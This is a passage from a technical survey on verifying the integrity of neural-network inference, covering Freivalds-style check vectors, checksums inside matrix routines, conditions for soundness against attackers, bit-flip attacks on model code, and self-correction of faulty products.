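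Cryptographic proofs are far slower. *Maverick* reports that Anthropic's FlashProve took 58.8 seconds on an H100 to prove one token from the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 model, and about 21 seconds to verify the proof. With Maverick, the laptop received and checked 7 to 15 tokens per second from the same model.

### Fresh check vectors without rereading the weights

A stored check vector is quick to use but slow to replace, and a user may want a new one after catching the server cheating, or even after every request. The ordinary way to replace the vectors is to multiply every weight matrix again. On the desktop, this took more than seven seconds for Qwen3-32B, mostly spent reading 32 GB of weights from disk.

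A check vector with only a few nonzero entries would be faster to prepare, because computing Ws would involve only a few columns of W. But it would miss most errors that affect only a few outputs. If 31 of 1,000 entries are nonzero and one output is wrong, the check has a 3.1% chance of including that output.

Maverick solves this with an error-correcting code. Before deployment, it multiplies W by a wide matrix G from coding theory and stores the result, Q = WG. To make a fresh check vector, it draws a vector e with only a few nonzero entries and sets s = Ge. Most entries of s are then generally nonzero, but

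Ws = WGe = Qe,

so computing Ws takes only the few columns of Q that e selects. The test is still whether y · s = x · Ws.

The matrix G spreads errors out, so if d is the difference between the claimed and correct outputs, dG has many nonzero entries even when d has only one. In one of Maverick's configurations, at least half of the entries of dG are nonzero, and e selects 31 entries at random. The chance that all 31 are zero is at most 1/2³¹. The selected entries can also cancel, with a probability of about one in two billion, so one round misses at most about one error in a billion. Two rounds reduce this to about one in 10¹⁸.

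The designers timed this configuration on a single processor thread with a fresh vector for every check. At n = 1,024, checking a vector-times-matrix product took 0.25 milliseconds, as long as computing it. At n = 4,096, the check took 0.91 milliseconds and the product 8.24, and at n = 16,384, the check took 3.95 milliseconds and the product 135. Advance preparation for the largest matrix took 273 seconds, as long as computing about 2,000 products of that size, but this includes preparation for a separate feature that hides the user's input from the server.

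For Qwen3-32B, Maverick used a different code and produced a complete set of fresh vectors in about 1.5 seconds, reading only 747 MB. With new vectors for every request, it handled short requests 1.5 to 3 times as fast as the ordinary method. For a 512-token prompt and a 128-token answer, the two methods were equally fast, because the ordinary method had time to finish in the background. Q takes up 256 GB of storage, eight times as much as the weights. A user who rarely changes vectors would gain little from Maverick.

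### Attention and the growing cache

Advance preparation does not work directly for attention, because both factors depend on the conversation. However, each new token adds one row to the matrix of values V in the key-value cache and leaves the existing rows unchanged. Chen and colleagues' system, VeriAttn, uses this to keep its check up to date.

Suppose the value cache V has t rows, one per token, each containing d numbers. The GPU multiplies a row a of t attention weights by V and returns u. A trusted environment on the main processor then compares u · w with a · (Vw), where w is a secret Gaussian check vector. Computing Vw from scratch would take t × d multiplications, as many as computing u. VeriAttn avoids this by storing Vw from the previous step and appending one number, the new row of V times w, which takes d multiplications. The comparison takes another t + d.

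With 10,000 tokens in the cache and d = 128, a common size, each round takes 10,256 multiplications, while recomputing u takes 1.28 million. Ten rounds therefore need about 12 times fewer multiplications than recomputation. On Qwen3-14B, Chen and colleagues measured 0.27 milliseconds for the check and 3.73 for recomputation, a 14-fold difference. For a 6,000-token prompt, the times were 0.036 and 0.41 seconds. These running times roughly match the operation counts, unlike in Veit's GPU tests, possibly in part because both the check and the recomputation ran on the CPU, where arithmetic is much slower relative to memory than on a GPU.

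The separate check of the softmax exponentials took 0.45 milliseconds per token, while recomputing them took 7.34 milliseconds. Chen and colleagues corrupted returned values by 1%, or by 0.01 for values smaller than 1. Both checks caught all 1,000 corrupted runs in each test and raised no false alarms in 1,000 clean ones.

These comparisons are with recomputation on the main processor, not with the time the GPU takes. For whole models, VeriAttn produced the first token 2.6 to 3.4 times as fast as an arrangement like Slalom's, in which the trusted environment computes softmax itself, and later tokens 3.9 to 5.4 times as fast. Chen and colleagues do not compare VeriAttn with an unprotected GPU, so their results do not show how much verification would slow an ordinary service.

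### Checksums inside the multiplication routine

Another way to avoid extra memory traffic is to run the check while the numbers are already on the chip. *V-ABFT* builds its checksum into a matrix multiplication routine for Huawei's Ascend 910B. This added 11.98% to the running time on average, and calculating the tolerance accounted for less than two percentage points of that. *V-ABFT* puts the overhead of running the product twice at over 200%, but doesn't explain why it is so high. A second run should add about 100%, plus the time for a comparison. Even compared with a 100% overhead, the checksum would add only about an eighth as much time.

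*Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference* reports similar overheads for complete language models. With checksums inside the multiplication routines, three Qwen2.5 models ran about 6% to 13% slower in bfloat16 on NVIDIA L40S GPUs, averaged over batches of 1 to 64 requests. Checking only whether outputs were too large slowed the models by less than 5%, and the two larger ones by almost nothing. In batches of 64, the checksums added only slightly more time than this simpler check. These figures exclude the time to calculate tolerances or limits, which was measured separately.

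The checksum in that paper is an extra input row equal to the sum of the others. With one token there is only one row to sum, so the extra row is a copy of it and the check computes the same product twice. This can still be fast, because the chip can fetch each weight once and use it for both rows. But like any check that uses the same copy of W as the product, it misses bit flips in the weights.

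Building a check into the routine means replacing the chip maker's code. In *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic*, Napolean, Srivastava and Periathambi (2026) instead left NVIDIA's int8 routine unchanged and ran a separate checking program on its output. On an H100, the check added 49% to the time for the product at n = 16,384 and 11% at n = 65,536. In an int8 medical language model, protection reduced throughput by 30%. Exact checks are simplest in int8, but int8 products are so fast that the memory traffic of a separate check takes up a larger share of the total time.

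Protecting only the most sensitive layers would reduce any of these overheads. But Huang and colleagues estimated the reduction by counting operations, and Veit's timings show that such counts can be far from the time a GPU takes.

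## Conditions for a check to hold against a deliberate attacker

Most detection rates in the fault experiments are for random errors, but an attacker can look for errors that a detector is likely to miss. Freivalds' bound holds for even the worst possible error, so in exact arithmetic an attacker gains no advantage from knowing how the check works. In the published theorems, this guarantee depends on conditions, mostly about what the attacker can know and alter. A floating-point check also loses the guarantee for errors below its tolerance.

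### An error fixed before the check vector is known

The bound does not apply to an attacker who knows the check vectors before choosing the error, and extra rounds hardly help. Each known vector puts one linear condition on the errors in a row of N outputs, so k vectors leave at least N − k dimensions of errors that pass. For a layer with 3,072 outputs, ten known vectors leave at least 3,062 dimensions. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* analyses the same case for a related check and concludes that the attacker's wrong value would pass with probability 1.

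*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* covers the case where each round uses a fresh random 0/1 vector only with probability λ and otherwise uses one that somebody chose. The bound on the chance that one round misses a wrong product then rises from 1/2 to 1 − λ/2. At λ = 0.8 the bound is 0.6, so twenty rounds miss a wrong product up to about once in 27,000 times, instead of once in a million.

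Computing a protocol's random challenge from the server's own output can remove the need for a second party, but it weakens the check. Lim and Yong (2026) show this in *Seal, Then Sample*. In their protocol, a server commits to the intermediate results of a language model, and a random challenge then selects which parts it must prove. If the challenge depends only on the commitment, a dishonest server can keep trying new commitments until the challenge misses the parts it faked. On GPT-2, one attempt took 12.5 milliseconds.

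Lim and Yong require a challenge from outside, such as a fresh number from the auditor, after the server has registered exactly one commitment for the request. This prevents the server from trying different commitments until it gets a challenge it can pass. If the vector in Freivalds' check were computed from the claimed product, an attacker could similarly search for a wrong product that passes. A soundness error of one in 16.8 million would then indicate how long that search takes rather than the chance that a wrong product is accepted. Lim and Yong's software includes Freivalds' check only as a separate diagnostic.

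### Reusing a secret check vector

A precomputed check uses one secret vector s for many products, which gives an attacker many attempts against the same secret. Tramèr and Boneh state that n uses increase the soundness error by at most a factor of n. This holds even if the attacker sees every verdict. The check rejects every wrong output until the first one passes, so the attacker can plan the whole sequence of errors in advance. Each error passes with probability at most 1/|S|, so the chance that any of the n errors passes is at most n/|S|.

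Each rejection reveals a little about s, because it rules out the values that would have let that error pass. *Maverick* lists this leakage as a weakness of Slalom. How much it matters depends on the number of attempts. Slalom's two rounds miss a wrong output about once in 1.1 trillion times. If an attacker corrupted all 50 layers of a network in each of a million answers, the chance of at least one error passing would be at most about 1 in 22,000. After a billion answers, it would be at most about 1 in 22.

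Those figures assume that the service keeps the same secret s through millions of alarms, which would be careless. The more realistic danger is that an error that has passed the check once will pass every time until someone replaces s.

The argument also assumes that the attacker sees only a single verdict for all the rounds together. If the attacker could see one round pass while another failed, the verdicts would no longer be predictable and the planned sequence would not cover every strategy. The design in *Trusted Hardware Acceleration* gives a single verdict for its authentication checks, and only after all of them finish, so that neither the verdict nor its timing shows which check failed.

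### The checker and the steps between products

A fault in the checking code can disable the check, so the guarantee assumes that the attacker cannot reach that code or its data. It also assumes that the attacker cannot suppress an alarm or replace a correct answer after it has passed the check.

A product check also cannot detect a corrupted activation function or rounding step, because the corruption only changes the input to the next product. The checker therefore has to compute each input itself from the last output it verified.

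The check also has to cover every product. In Lim and Yong's largest test, on Llama-2-70B, the server divided the computation into 163 parts. It proved the two parts that contain the prompt and the answer, plus three chosen at random from the other 161. A single wrong part among those 161 had less than a 2% chance of being selected.

### How Slalom meets the conditions

Under Tramèr and Boneh's definition of security, a system has *t-integrity* if, for every input and every attacker with realistic computing power, the user accepts a wrong final answer with probability less than t. Aborting does not count as a failure, so an attacker can still stop the service.

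Slalom divides the work between an untrusted GPU and an enclave, a trusted environment inside the main processor. For a request, it proceeds as follows:

1. The user sends the input x₁ to the enclave over an encrypted and authenticated channel.
2. The GPU runs the network and gives the enclave its claimed output yᵢ for every linear layer.
3. The enclave checks y₁ against x₁ with its secret vectors.
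4. If y₁ passes, the enclave applies the activation function itself to get x₂, and then checks y₂ against x₂.
5. It continues through the network and sends the final answer to the user only if every layer has passed.

This arrangement meets most of the conditions. The GPU never receives s, so its errors cannot depend on s. The enclave starts from the correct input and calculates each later input itself, so a corrupted activation function on the GPU cannot affect those inputs. The answer reaches the user only through the enclave, so the arrangement needs no separate alarm that an attacker could suppress. For VGG16, the nonlinear steps take only about 1.5% of the computation on one processor thread, so running them inside the enclave is practical.

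For n layers with k rounds each, t is the n/|S|ᵏ given earlier, with a tiny correction because the random numbers are pseudorandom rather than truly random. The paper subtracts this correction but should add it, because imperfect randomness can only help the attacker.

For a remote user, the result holds only if the enclave behaves like a trusted third party. Slalom uses Intel's SGX enclaves, which encrypt and authenticate their memory and can prove to a user which code they run. By 2018, researchers had published several attacks that extract secrets from SGX. Tramèr and Boneh consider most of these a minor concern, because a standard network performs the same operations whatever the input. That argument is reasonable for the privacy of the input, but an attack that read the secret s from the enclave would also break integrity. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that a truly secure enclave might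 require changes to the processor.

The check also depends on the enclave receiving correct weights. When the server owns the model, it supplies the weights to the enclave, which cannot detect whether they are already corrupt. The enclave sends each user the answer and a commitment to the model it used, but this helps only if the user has a trustworthy commitment to compare it with.

*Maverick* runs the check on the user's own computer with replaceable vectors, so it needs neither the enclave nor the long-lived secret. The prepared data contain no secrets and come from public weights, so anyone can recompute them to confirm that they are correct.

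### Throughput compared with an enclave and a GPU

Tramèr and Boneh tested Slalom on a desktop Intel processor with an NVIDIA TITAN XP. They compared it with running the whole network inside the enclave, which gives the same integrity without any need for Freivalds' check:

| Model | Throughput relative to the enclave alone |
|---|---|
| VGG16 | up to 20.3 times |
| ResNets of 18 to 152 layers | 6.6 to 14.4 times |
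| MobileNet, modified to suit the check | 6.4 times |
| MobileNet, standard | 3.6 times |

The paper's headline range of 6 to 20 times leaves out the standard MobileNet, where checking saves less because the model does few multiplications per layer.

The large gain seems to come mainly from the saving in computation. VGG16 takes up about 500 MB, far more than the enclave's 128 MB of protected memory, so avoiding that limit could also contribute. But the gain was still 19.5 times in a repeat of the test on the same processor outside the enclave, where that limit does not apply.

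An unprotected GPU is much faster than either arrangement, processing 900 MobileNet images per second compared with 16 in the enclave. A gain of 3.6 times would bring Slalom to about 58 images per second, roughly a sixteenth of the GPU's speed. The GPU accounted for at most 10% of Slalom's running time, so most of the delay came from the enclave. Slalom therefore helps someone who already needs an enclave, but an operator adding protection to a GPU service would see a large slowdown with this hardware.

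### A protected module beside the GPU

*Trusted Hardware Acceleration* (October 2026) proposes a much smaller trusted part. Its system lets two servers jointly run a model on data that neither server's main software can see. Each server has a protected module next to the GPU's cache, which would occupy about 0.05% of the area of an NVIDIA A100 chip. The design assumes that everything else on one of the servers, including the operating system and the GPU, may be malicious.

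The system mainly relies on authentication tags. Each secret number has three tags, and the GPU has to process these along with the number itself. The modules compare the tags with secret keys before they use or release a result. This already catches wrong matrix products, so the design needs Freivalds' check only when a module has to use a GPU's product before the next tag comparison. In that case the module:

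1. confirms that A and B are the intended matrices;
2. stores the claimed product C where the GPU cannot change it;
3. draws secret check vectors and tests C;
4. uses only the stored copy that passed.

For Q checks of s rounds each over a field of p elements, the theorem limits the chance of using any wrong product to at most Q/pˢ. With p = 2⁶¹ − 1 and three rounds, the chance over four billion checks is at most about 1 in 2¹⁵¹.

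The team disabled this optional check in its evaluation, and its reference software includes every algorithm except this one. The design therefore has a carefully stated bound but no evidence of how the check performs in practice.

The proof assumes that the module's code, memory and arithmetic are correct, that no one physically attacks the module, and that outside software cannot push its clock or voltage beyond safe limits. If a deployed module failed to meet any of these conditions, the bound of 1 in 2¹⁵¹ on the probability of an undetected error would not apply.

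### Self-checking and outside checking

Many of the checks in the fault experiments ran on the same GPU as the matrix product. That is usually reasonable for accidental faults, because a defective multiplier does not adapt its errors to the check vector, and a fault that disturbs the check is more likely to make the two sides disagree than match.

A check that runs on the GPU can't be trusted if an attacker controls the GPU, because the same device holds the check vector and reports the result. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration* rejects checking on the GPU's own processors for this reason. Trusting them would also mean trusting the GPU's caches, memory controllers and driver interface. A separate checker leaves less hardware and software that has to be trusted. It doesn't need to be as fast as the GPU, because Freivalds' check takes much less computation than the product.

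A separate checker is most useful if it can test the result itself. *Detecting Fault Injection Attacks with Runtime Verification* (Kassem and Falcone, 2019) describes small monitors that detect when a program takes a wrong path through its code. A monitor can run inside the program or remotely in a secure environment, but even a remote monitor relies on the program to report each step. The paper's proofs also assume that at least one of two copies of every report arrives. Freivalds' check needs only the inputs, the claimed output and trustworthy data about the weights.

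However, separation does not protect against accidental errors in the checker. The theorems for Slalom and the protected module both assume that the trusted hardware works correctly. Operators of large fleets have reported that about one processor in a thousand silently corrupts data. At that rate, some checkers will also be defective.

### Faults in the code that runs the model

An attack can ruin a model without changing any of its weights. *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents FrameFlip, which flips a single bit in the code of a shared software library. On real hardware, this left four kinds of image classifier no better than random guessing. The attacker did not need to know the weights or the type of model, and the bits identified in the paper did almost equal damage to different models. The damage lasted until the machine restarted.

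FrameFlip is reported to evade all known defences, but none of the eight defences in the comparison checks matrix products. They include RADAR, whose signatures of the weights would still match because the attack damages the linear-algebra library instead. Li and colleagues chose that library because machine-learning software depends on it for matrix multiplication, so the wrong answers probably begin as wrong products, which Freivalds' check is designed to detect. The check's guarantee would not hold if the checker computed its side of the comparison with the same damaged library. Slalom's enclave runs a separate library that Tramèr and Boneh wrote for it.

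The problem is larger for models compiled into standalone programs that contain all their own mathematical routines. In *BitShield*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) flipped every code bit in 13 such programs, one at a time. On average, 2.9% of the flips reduced the model to random guessing, and about 80% of those made it give the same label to most inputs. In the OpenBLAS experiment described earlier, fewer than 0.1% of the reversed jumps lowered accuracy. The two tests changed different things, but a compiled model also contains little unused code.

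Quantisation helped less against bit flips in code than it does against attacks on weights. The paper reports no notable difference between quantised and floating-point programs, but by its own counts 0.5% to 2.2% of the code bits were critical in the three quantised programs, compared with 2.8% to 3.5% in their floating-point versions. The lower share would reduce the risk from a random flip, but an attacker could still choose from more than 11,000 critical bits in each program.

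BitShield's defence is built into the compiled program and monitors the network's internal behaviour for signs of an abnormal decision. The monitor needs certain numbers, which the program stores in scrambled form and can recover only with a correct checksum of its own code. If the code changes, the numbers come out wrong and the monitor should raise an alarm. In tests with attackers who knew the whole design, BitShield stopped 97.5% of attempts and added 2.5% to the running time on average. The share stopped might be different for untested attacks.

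Unlike Freivalds' check, BitShield covers code outside the matrix products. What a product check could notice depends on where the damage appears and how much of the network the checker follows for itself:

| Effect of the code fault | Check of each product alone | Slalom-style checker that also runs the steps between |
|---|---|---|
| a matrix product is wrong | detects | detects |
| a layer returns zeros instead of its product | detects, unless zero is correct | detects, unless zero is correct |
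| an activation function is wrong | misses | unaffected, because it uses its own result |
| the program skips a whole layer | misses if it checks only the products it receives | detects the missing or wrong output |
| the program picks the wrong label from correct outputs | misses | unaffected if it picks the label itself |

"Detects" assumes exact arithmetic, a secret check vector and an intact checker, and allows for the soundness error.

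The second row matches an example in the BitShield paper, in which a damaged final layer returns only zeros and the model always gives the same label. With the earlier weights [[5, 6], [7, 8]], the input (1, 2) should give (19, 22). If the layer returns (0, 0) instead, the check with s = (2, 3) compares 0 with 104 and rejects the output.

Compiled models may be awkward to check. Compilers often merge several operations into one routine, so the result of a matrix product may never exist separately from the activation function that follows it. The program would have to make that result available before applying the activation function.

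## Self-correction and recovery after a detected error

Freivalds' check can detect a wrong product but does not correct it. The simplest response is to recompute the product and check it again. This suits rare, transient faults. If one product in a million is wrong, recomputing the rejected ones adds about a millionth to the computation.

Recomputing does not help when the same inputs always produce the same error. Intel's Pentium processor had such a defect in the 1990s because its division table lacked five entries, so certain pairs of numbers always gave a slightly wrong quotient. In *Reflections on the Pentium division bug*, Blum and Wasserman (1996) suggested building checkers and correctors into hardware and software. A self-corrector avoids repeating the error by running the faulty program on random inputs instead of the original ones.

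### Self-correctors and self-testers

The theory comes from Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum (1994), in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*. Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, summarises their two main definitions. Both concern a program P that should compute a function f, and a failure probability β that the user chooses:

- **Self-corrector.** If P is wrong on at most a fraction ε of random inputs, the self-corrector returns the right value f(x) for every input x with probability at least 1 − β.
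- **Self-tester.** This procedure estimates whether P is good enough to correct. It has two thresholds. If P's error rate is below the lower one, P passes with probability at least 1 − β, and if the rate is above the higher one, P fails with the same probability. In between, either verdict is possible.

Both procedures run P without looking inside it, so they also work for a different program or chip.

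Self-correction requires a function f to be random self-reducible, meaning that f(x) can easily be computed from the values of f at a few random inputs. Each input must be uniformly random on its own, but the inputs may depend on one another. The simplest case is a function with f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y), which MIT's *Testing & Correcting Linear Functions* calls linear. To find f(x), the corrector draws a random r and computes f(x + r) − f(r).

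The self-tester for multiplication modulo a number R uses the same property. It draws random numbers x₁, x₂ and y and tests whether P's answers for x₁y and x₂y add up to its answer for (x₁ + x₂)y. A program that always returned zero would pass, so a second test checks whether raising x by one raises the answer by y. The thresholds are error rates of 1/864 and 1/16. For a failure probability of one in a million, the first test needs about 17,500 repetitions, so it suits occasional inspection better than checking every request.

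### Splitting a matrix product

For a matrix product modulo a prime p, the corrector works as follows:

1. Draw matrices A₁ and B₁ with entries chosen uniformly and independently from 0 to p − 1.
2. Set A₂ = A − A₁ and B₂ = B − B₁.
3. Run the program on four pairs and add the results: AB = A₁B₁ + A₁B₂ + A₂B₁ + A₂B₂.
4. Repeat with new random matrices and return the most common answer.

Take A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]] again, with p = 101. Suppose the random draws are A₁ = [[40, 95], [7, 62]] and B₁ = [[88, 13], [54, 29]]. Then A₂ = [[62, 8], [97, 43]] and B₂ = [[18, 94], [54, 80]], and the four products are:

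| Product | Result modulo 101 |
|---|---|
| A₁B₁ | [[65, 43], [25, 71]] |
| A₁B₂ | [[93, 48], [40, 63]] |
| A₂B₁ | [[30, 28], [51, 84]] |
| A₂B₂ | [[33, 4], [28, 34]] |
| Sum | [[19, 22], [43, 50]] |

The program never receives A or B, and each of the four calls has uniformly random operands, whatever A and B are. A₁ is uniformly random by construction. A₂ is too, because for a fixed entry a of A, each possible value v in A₂ comes from exactly one value in A₁, namely a − v. The same holds for B₁ and B₂, and the draws for A and B are independent.

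If P is wrong on a fraction ε of random pairs, the chance that at least one of the four answers is wrong is at most 4ε, even though the calls are not independent (A₁ and A₂ always add up to A). With ε = 1/16, each repetition is right with probability at least 3/4, so the right answer soon wins a majority of the votes. For modular multiplication, which uses the same four-product formula, Warmbrand gives 12 ln(1/β) repetitions for a failure probability of β. With β = 10⁻⁶, that is 166 repetitions, or 664 products.

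The corrector needs far fewer products with Freivalds' check than with a vote, because it can stop at the first answer that passes. If P is right on a fraction α of random inputs, all four answers in an attempt are right with probability at least 1 − 4(1 − α) = 4α − 3, so the corrector needs at most 1/(4α − 3) attempts on average. At α = 15/16, that is 1⅓ attempts, or about five products.

Even five products take much more computation than one, and quantised models would slow down by more than the extra operations alone would cause. An int8 weight takes 8 bits, but a random number modulo Slalom's prime takes 24, so the split matrices would no longer fit the int8 circuits that make quantised inference fast.

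The formula 1/(4α − 3) gives no guarantee when P is right on three quarters of inputs or fewer. Later work removes this limit. *Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions via Additive Combinatorics* (2022) starts from a program that is right on any fraction α of random inputs and builds one that works on every input, but the running time grows very quickly as α shrinks. According to *Matrix Multiplication Reductions* (2024), Hirahara and Shimizu cut the extra factor to about 1/α. Couteau, Melissaris and Sajith (2026), in *Hardness Self-Amplification in Linear Algebra and Fine-Grained Cryptography*, remove the remaining logarithmic factors over every finite field. They change the matrices in small random steps until they reach a pair that P multiplies correctly. A typical step adds uvᵀ to A, where u and v are random vectors. This changes the product AB by u(vᵀB), which takes about n² operations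 to compute and subtract.

### Persistent faults and corrupted weights

These guarantees depend on how often P gives wrong results on random inputs, which in hardware depends on the kind of fault. A transient fault usually corrupts only one of many calls, so a self-corrector can handle it, but so can simply recomputing the product once.

A self-corrector is more useful against a permanent defect that only certain operands trigger, as in the Pentium. Random operands mostly avoid the defect, while repeating the original calculation gives the same wrong answer. This is harder for large matrix products. Suppose one multiplier in ten thousand is defective and gives a wrong result for one pair of operands in a million. A product of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes 69 billion multiplications, so about seven million go through the defective unit and about seven of those come out wrong. The whole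 product is then correct only about 0.1% of the time, but the four-product method needs it to be correct 75% of the time.

In that example, nearly every entry of the product is still correct. Couteau and colleagues also cover programs that get only some of the entries right. The running time then grows roughly with 1/ε², where ε is the amount by which the share of correct entries exceeds random guessing. This result is asymptotic, and nobody seems to have tried it on defective AI hardware. If a defect destroys every output, a self-corrector cannot recover the product and the operator needs another processor.

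Self-correction fails for a different reason when the weights are corrupted. If the stored matrix has changed from W to W + E, the corrector splits W + E, and the four products add up to X(W + E). Every repetition gives this same wrong answer, so the vote selects it unanimously. In the terms of the theory, P has computed the products correctly, but the corrector received the wrong input.

The theorems also assume that P is fixed before the corrector draws its random matrices, so they do not cover an attacker who can change answers while the corrector runs.

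### Fault injection on cryptographic code

In *Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks*, Erata, Chiu and colleagues (2024) tested self-correction against deliberate faults in cryptographic software. They protected four basic operations and two complete algorithms, RSA-CRT (a fast way to produce RSA digital signatures) and key generation in Kyber (an encryption scheme designed to withstand quantum computers). For RSA, they split the secret exponent x into x₁ + x₂ and multiplied aˣ¹ by aˣ². For Kyber, they protected the number theoretic transform, a relative of the Fourier transform that works on integers modulo a prime. The transform is linear, so they could use the f(x + r) − f(r) rule.

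The protected code ran each calculation ten times with fresh random numbers and took a majority vote. The team then made 1,280 attempts to disturb each function on a microcontroller and counted the wrong outputs:

| Operation | Unprotected | Protected | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| modular exponentiation | 165 | 9 | 94.6% |
| modular multiplication | 168 | 1 | 99.4% |
| number theoretic transform | 63 | 5 | 92.1% |
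| polynomial multiplication | 196 | 14 | 92.9% |
| RSA-CRT | 168 | 7 | 95.8% |
| Kyber key generation | 172 | 4 | 97.7% |

The counts show that the method reduces faults by an average of 95.4%, not "to 95.4%" as written in the abstract.

The experiment does not show how much of this came from the random splitting, because Erata and colleagues compared the protected code with unprotected code, not with a vote over ten plain repetitions. Such a vote might have done nearly as well against transient faults. Random splitting has a separate benefit in cryptography, where it makes secrets harder to infer from a chip's power use.

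If each attempt disturbed the program only briefly, it should have corrupted at most one or two of the ten votes. The remaining failures therefore probably came from code that all ten repetitions share. Some faults did damage memory allocation without causing a crash, and the team counted those as successful attacks. The method also leaves the random number generator unprotected.

The analysis assumes that faults are independent, and its formula for the number of repetitions contains a mistake. For a 1% fault rate and two calls per repetition, the general bound quoted in the paper gives about 8.5 × ln(1/δ) repetitions, where δ is the accepted chance of failure. The paper's final formula gives 19,600 × ln(1/δ), and the number rises as faults become rarer.

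Erata and colleagues listed the four-product rule for matrices but did not test it. According to *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (2026), researchers have since extended the approach to small neural networks on microcontrollers, covering matrix products, convolutions and the sigmoid activation function. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (2024) describes a system that automatically finds suitable rules, including one for the sigmoid.

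### Random splitting in floating point

Random splitting has no direct counterpart in floating point, because the real numbers lack the uniform distribution that disguises inputs in modular arithmetic. Rounding can also erase the value being split. If a corrector splits the bfloat16 weight 0.75 using the random number 1,000, the other part should be −999.25, but bfloat16 numbers of that size are four apart, so it rounds to −1,000. The two parts then add up to zero instead of 0.75.

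A smaller random number would preserve more of the weight, but the split values would stay close to the original and might trigger the same defect. Majority voting also becomes harder, because two correct answers can differ in their last digits. *Self Testing / Correcting for Polynomials and for Approximate Functions* (Gemmell, Lipton and colleagues, 1991) extended the theory to approximate answers, but an approximate corrector cannot guarantee the exact result.

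### Repairing only the wrong entries

When only a few entries are wrong, finding and recomputing them takes less computation than repeating the whole product. Recomputing one entry of an n × n product takes n multiplications, so recomputing k entries takes kn, but finding the wrong entries is the harder step.

If there is only one error, the all-ones check identifies its row, and Gąsieniec and colleagues recompute that row. For the Gemma-7B layer with a 1,000-token prompt, this takes a thousandth of the original work. With one token, the row is the entire product, so recomputing it saves no work.

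One randomised method corrects k errors in C, the computed product of n × n matrices A and B, in about n² + kn steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. It assigns random numbers to the rows and columns and groups the entries of C by the sum of their row and column numbers. It then uses polynomial multiplication to calculate each group's correct total without computing AB, and compares this with the actual total. If there are at least 3k possible numbers, a given wrong entry is the only error in its group at least two thirds of the time, and the difference between the totals is then the exact correction for that entry. The method repeats this with new random numbers and takes a majority vote for each entry. For n = 4,096 and 100 errors, n² + kn is about 17 million, compared with 69 billion for the full product, although the omitted factors would narrow the gap.

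The number of errors is usually unknown, so the program can start with a small guess and keep multiplying it by four until the repaired matrix passes Freivalds' check. For integer matrices, *Correcting matrix products over the ring of integers* (2023) gives a method that uses no random numbers. It takes on the order of k²n + √k × n² operations to correct an n × n product with at most k wrong entries.

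Roche (2018), in *Error correction in fast matrix multiplication and inverse*, reduces the computation needed when there are many errors. His algorithm uses random vectors to find the wrong rows, treats the errors in each row as a polynomial with few terms, and recovers that polynomial from its values at a few points. Apart from logarithmic factors, it is never slower than recomputing the product with the same fast multiplication method, even if every entry is wrong. It works best when the errors form a compact block, which is encouraging for defects that corrupt whole blocks of output. However, it relies on exact arithmetic. Roche says that using it on real numbers requires "the unrealistic assumption of infinite precision", because he has not worked out how to separate faults from rounding errors.

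Locating errors by row and column, as in ABFT, is simpler and works in floating point. The program recomputes every entry whose row and column both failed the check. Three errors in different rows and columns leave nine entries to recompute, which takes 9n multiplications. Errors below the tolerance remain. Le Fèvre and colleagues found that this kind of repair added almost no overhead at low error rates, but they tested wrong results with intact inputs and left memory corruption to future work.

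### Responses to passing and persistent faults

All these repairs recompute entries from the stored matrices, so they cannot correct a changed weight. The operator has to restore the weight first, from a clean copy or with an error-correcting code. Setting the affected weights to zero, as RADAR does, recovers most of the accuracy but not the original weights.

| Fault | Recomputing on the same hardware | Self-corrector | Suitable response |
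|---|---|---|---|
| passing arithmetic fault | works | works, but takes at least four products | recompute the product or its wrong entries |
| defect that certain operands trigger | repeats the error | works if random operands rarely trigger it | recompute on another processor |
| defect that ruins every product | fails | fails | replace the processor |
| changed weight | repeats the error | repeats the error | restore the weight, then recompute |
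| corrupted key-value cache | repeats the error | repeats the error | rebuild the cache from the text |

A rejected output does not show which of these faults occurred, but recomputing it can narrow down the cause. If the second result passes, the fault was probably temporary. If a precomputed check rejects the second result too, a changed weight or a permanent defect is more likely, and comparing a hash of the stored weights with a hash of the clean weights can help tell them apart.

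In floating point, a second rejection may also be a false alarm. If the GPU returns identical bits each time and the check reuses the same vector, a harmless rounding error that exceeds the tolerance once will exceed it again.
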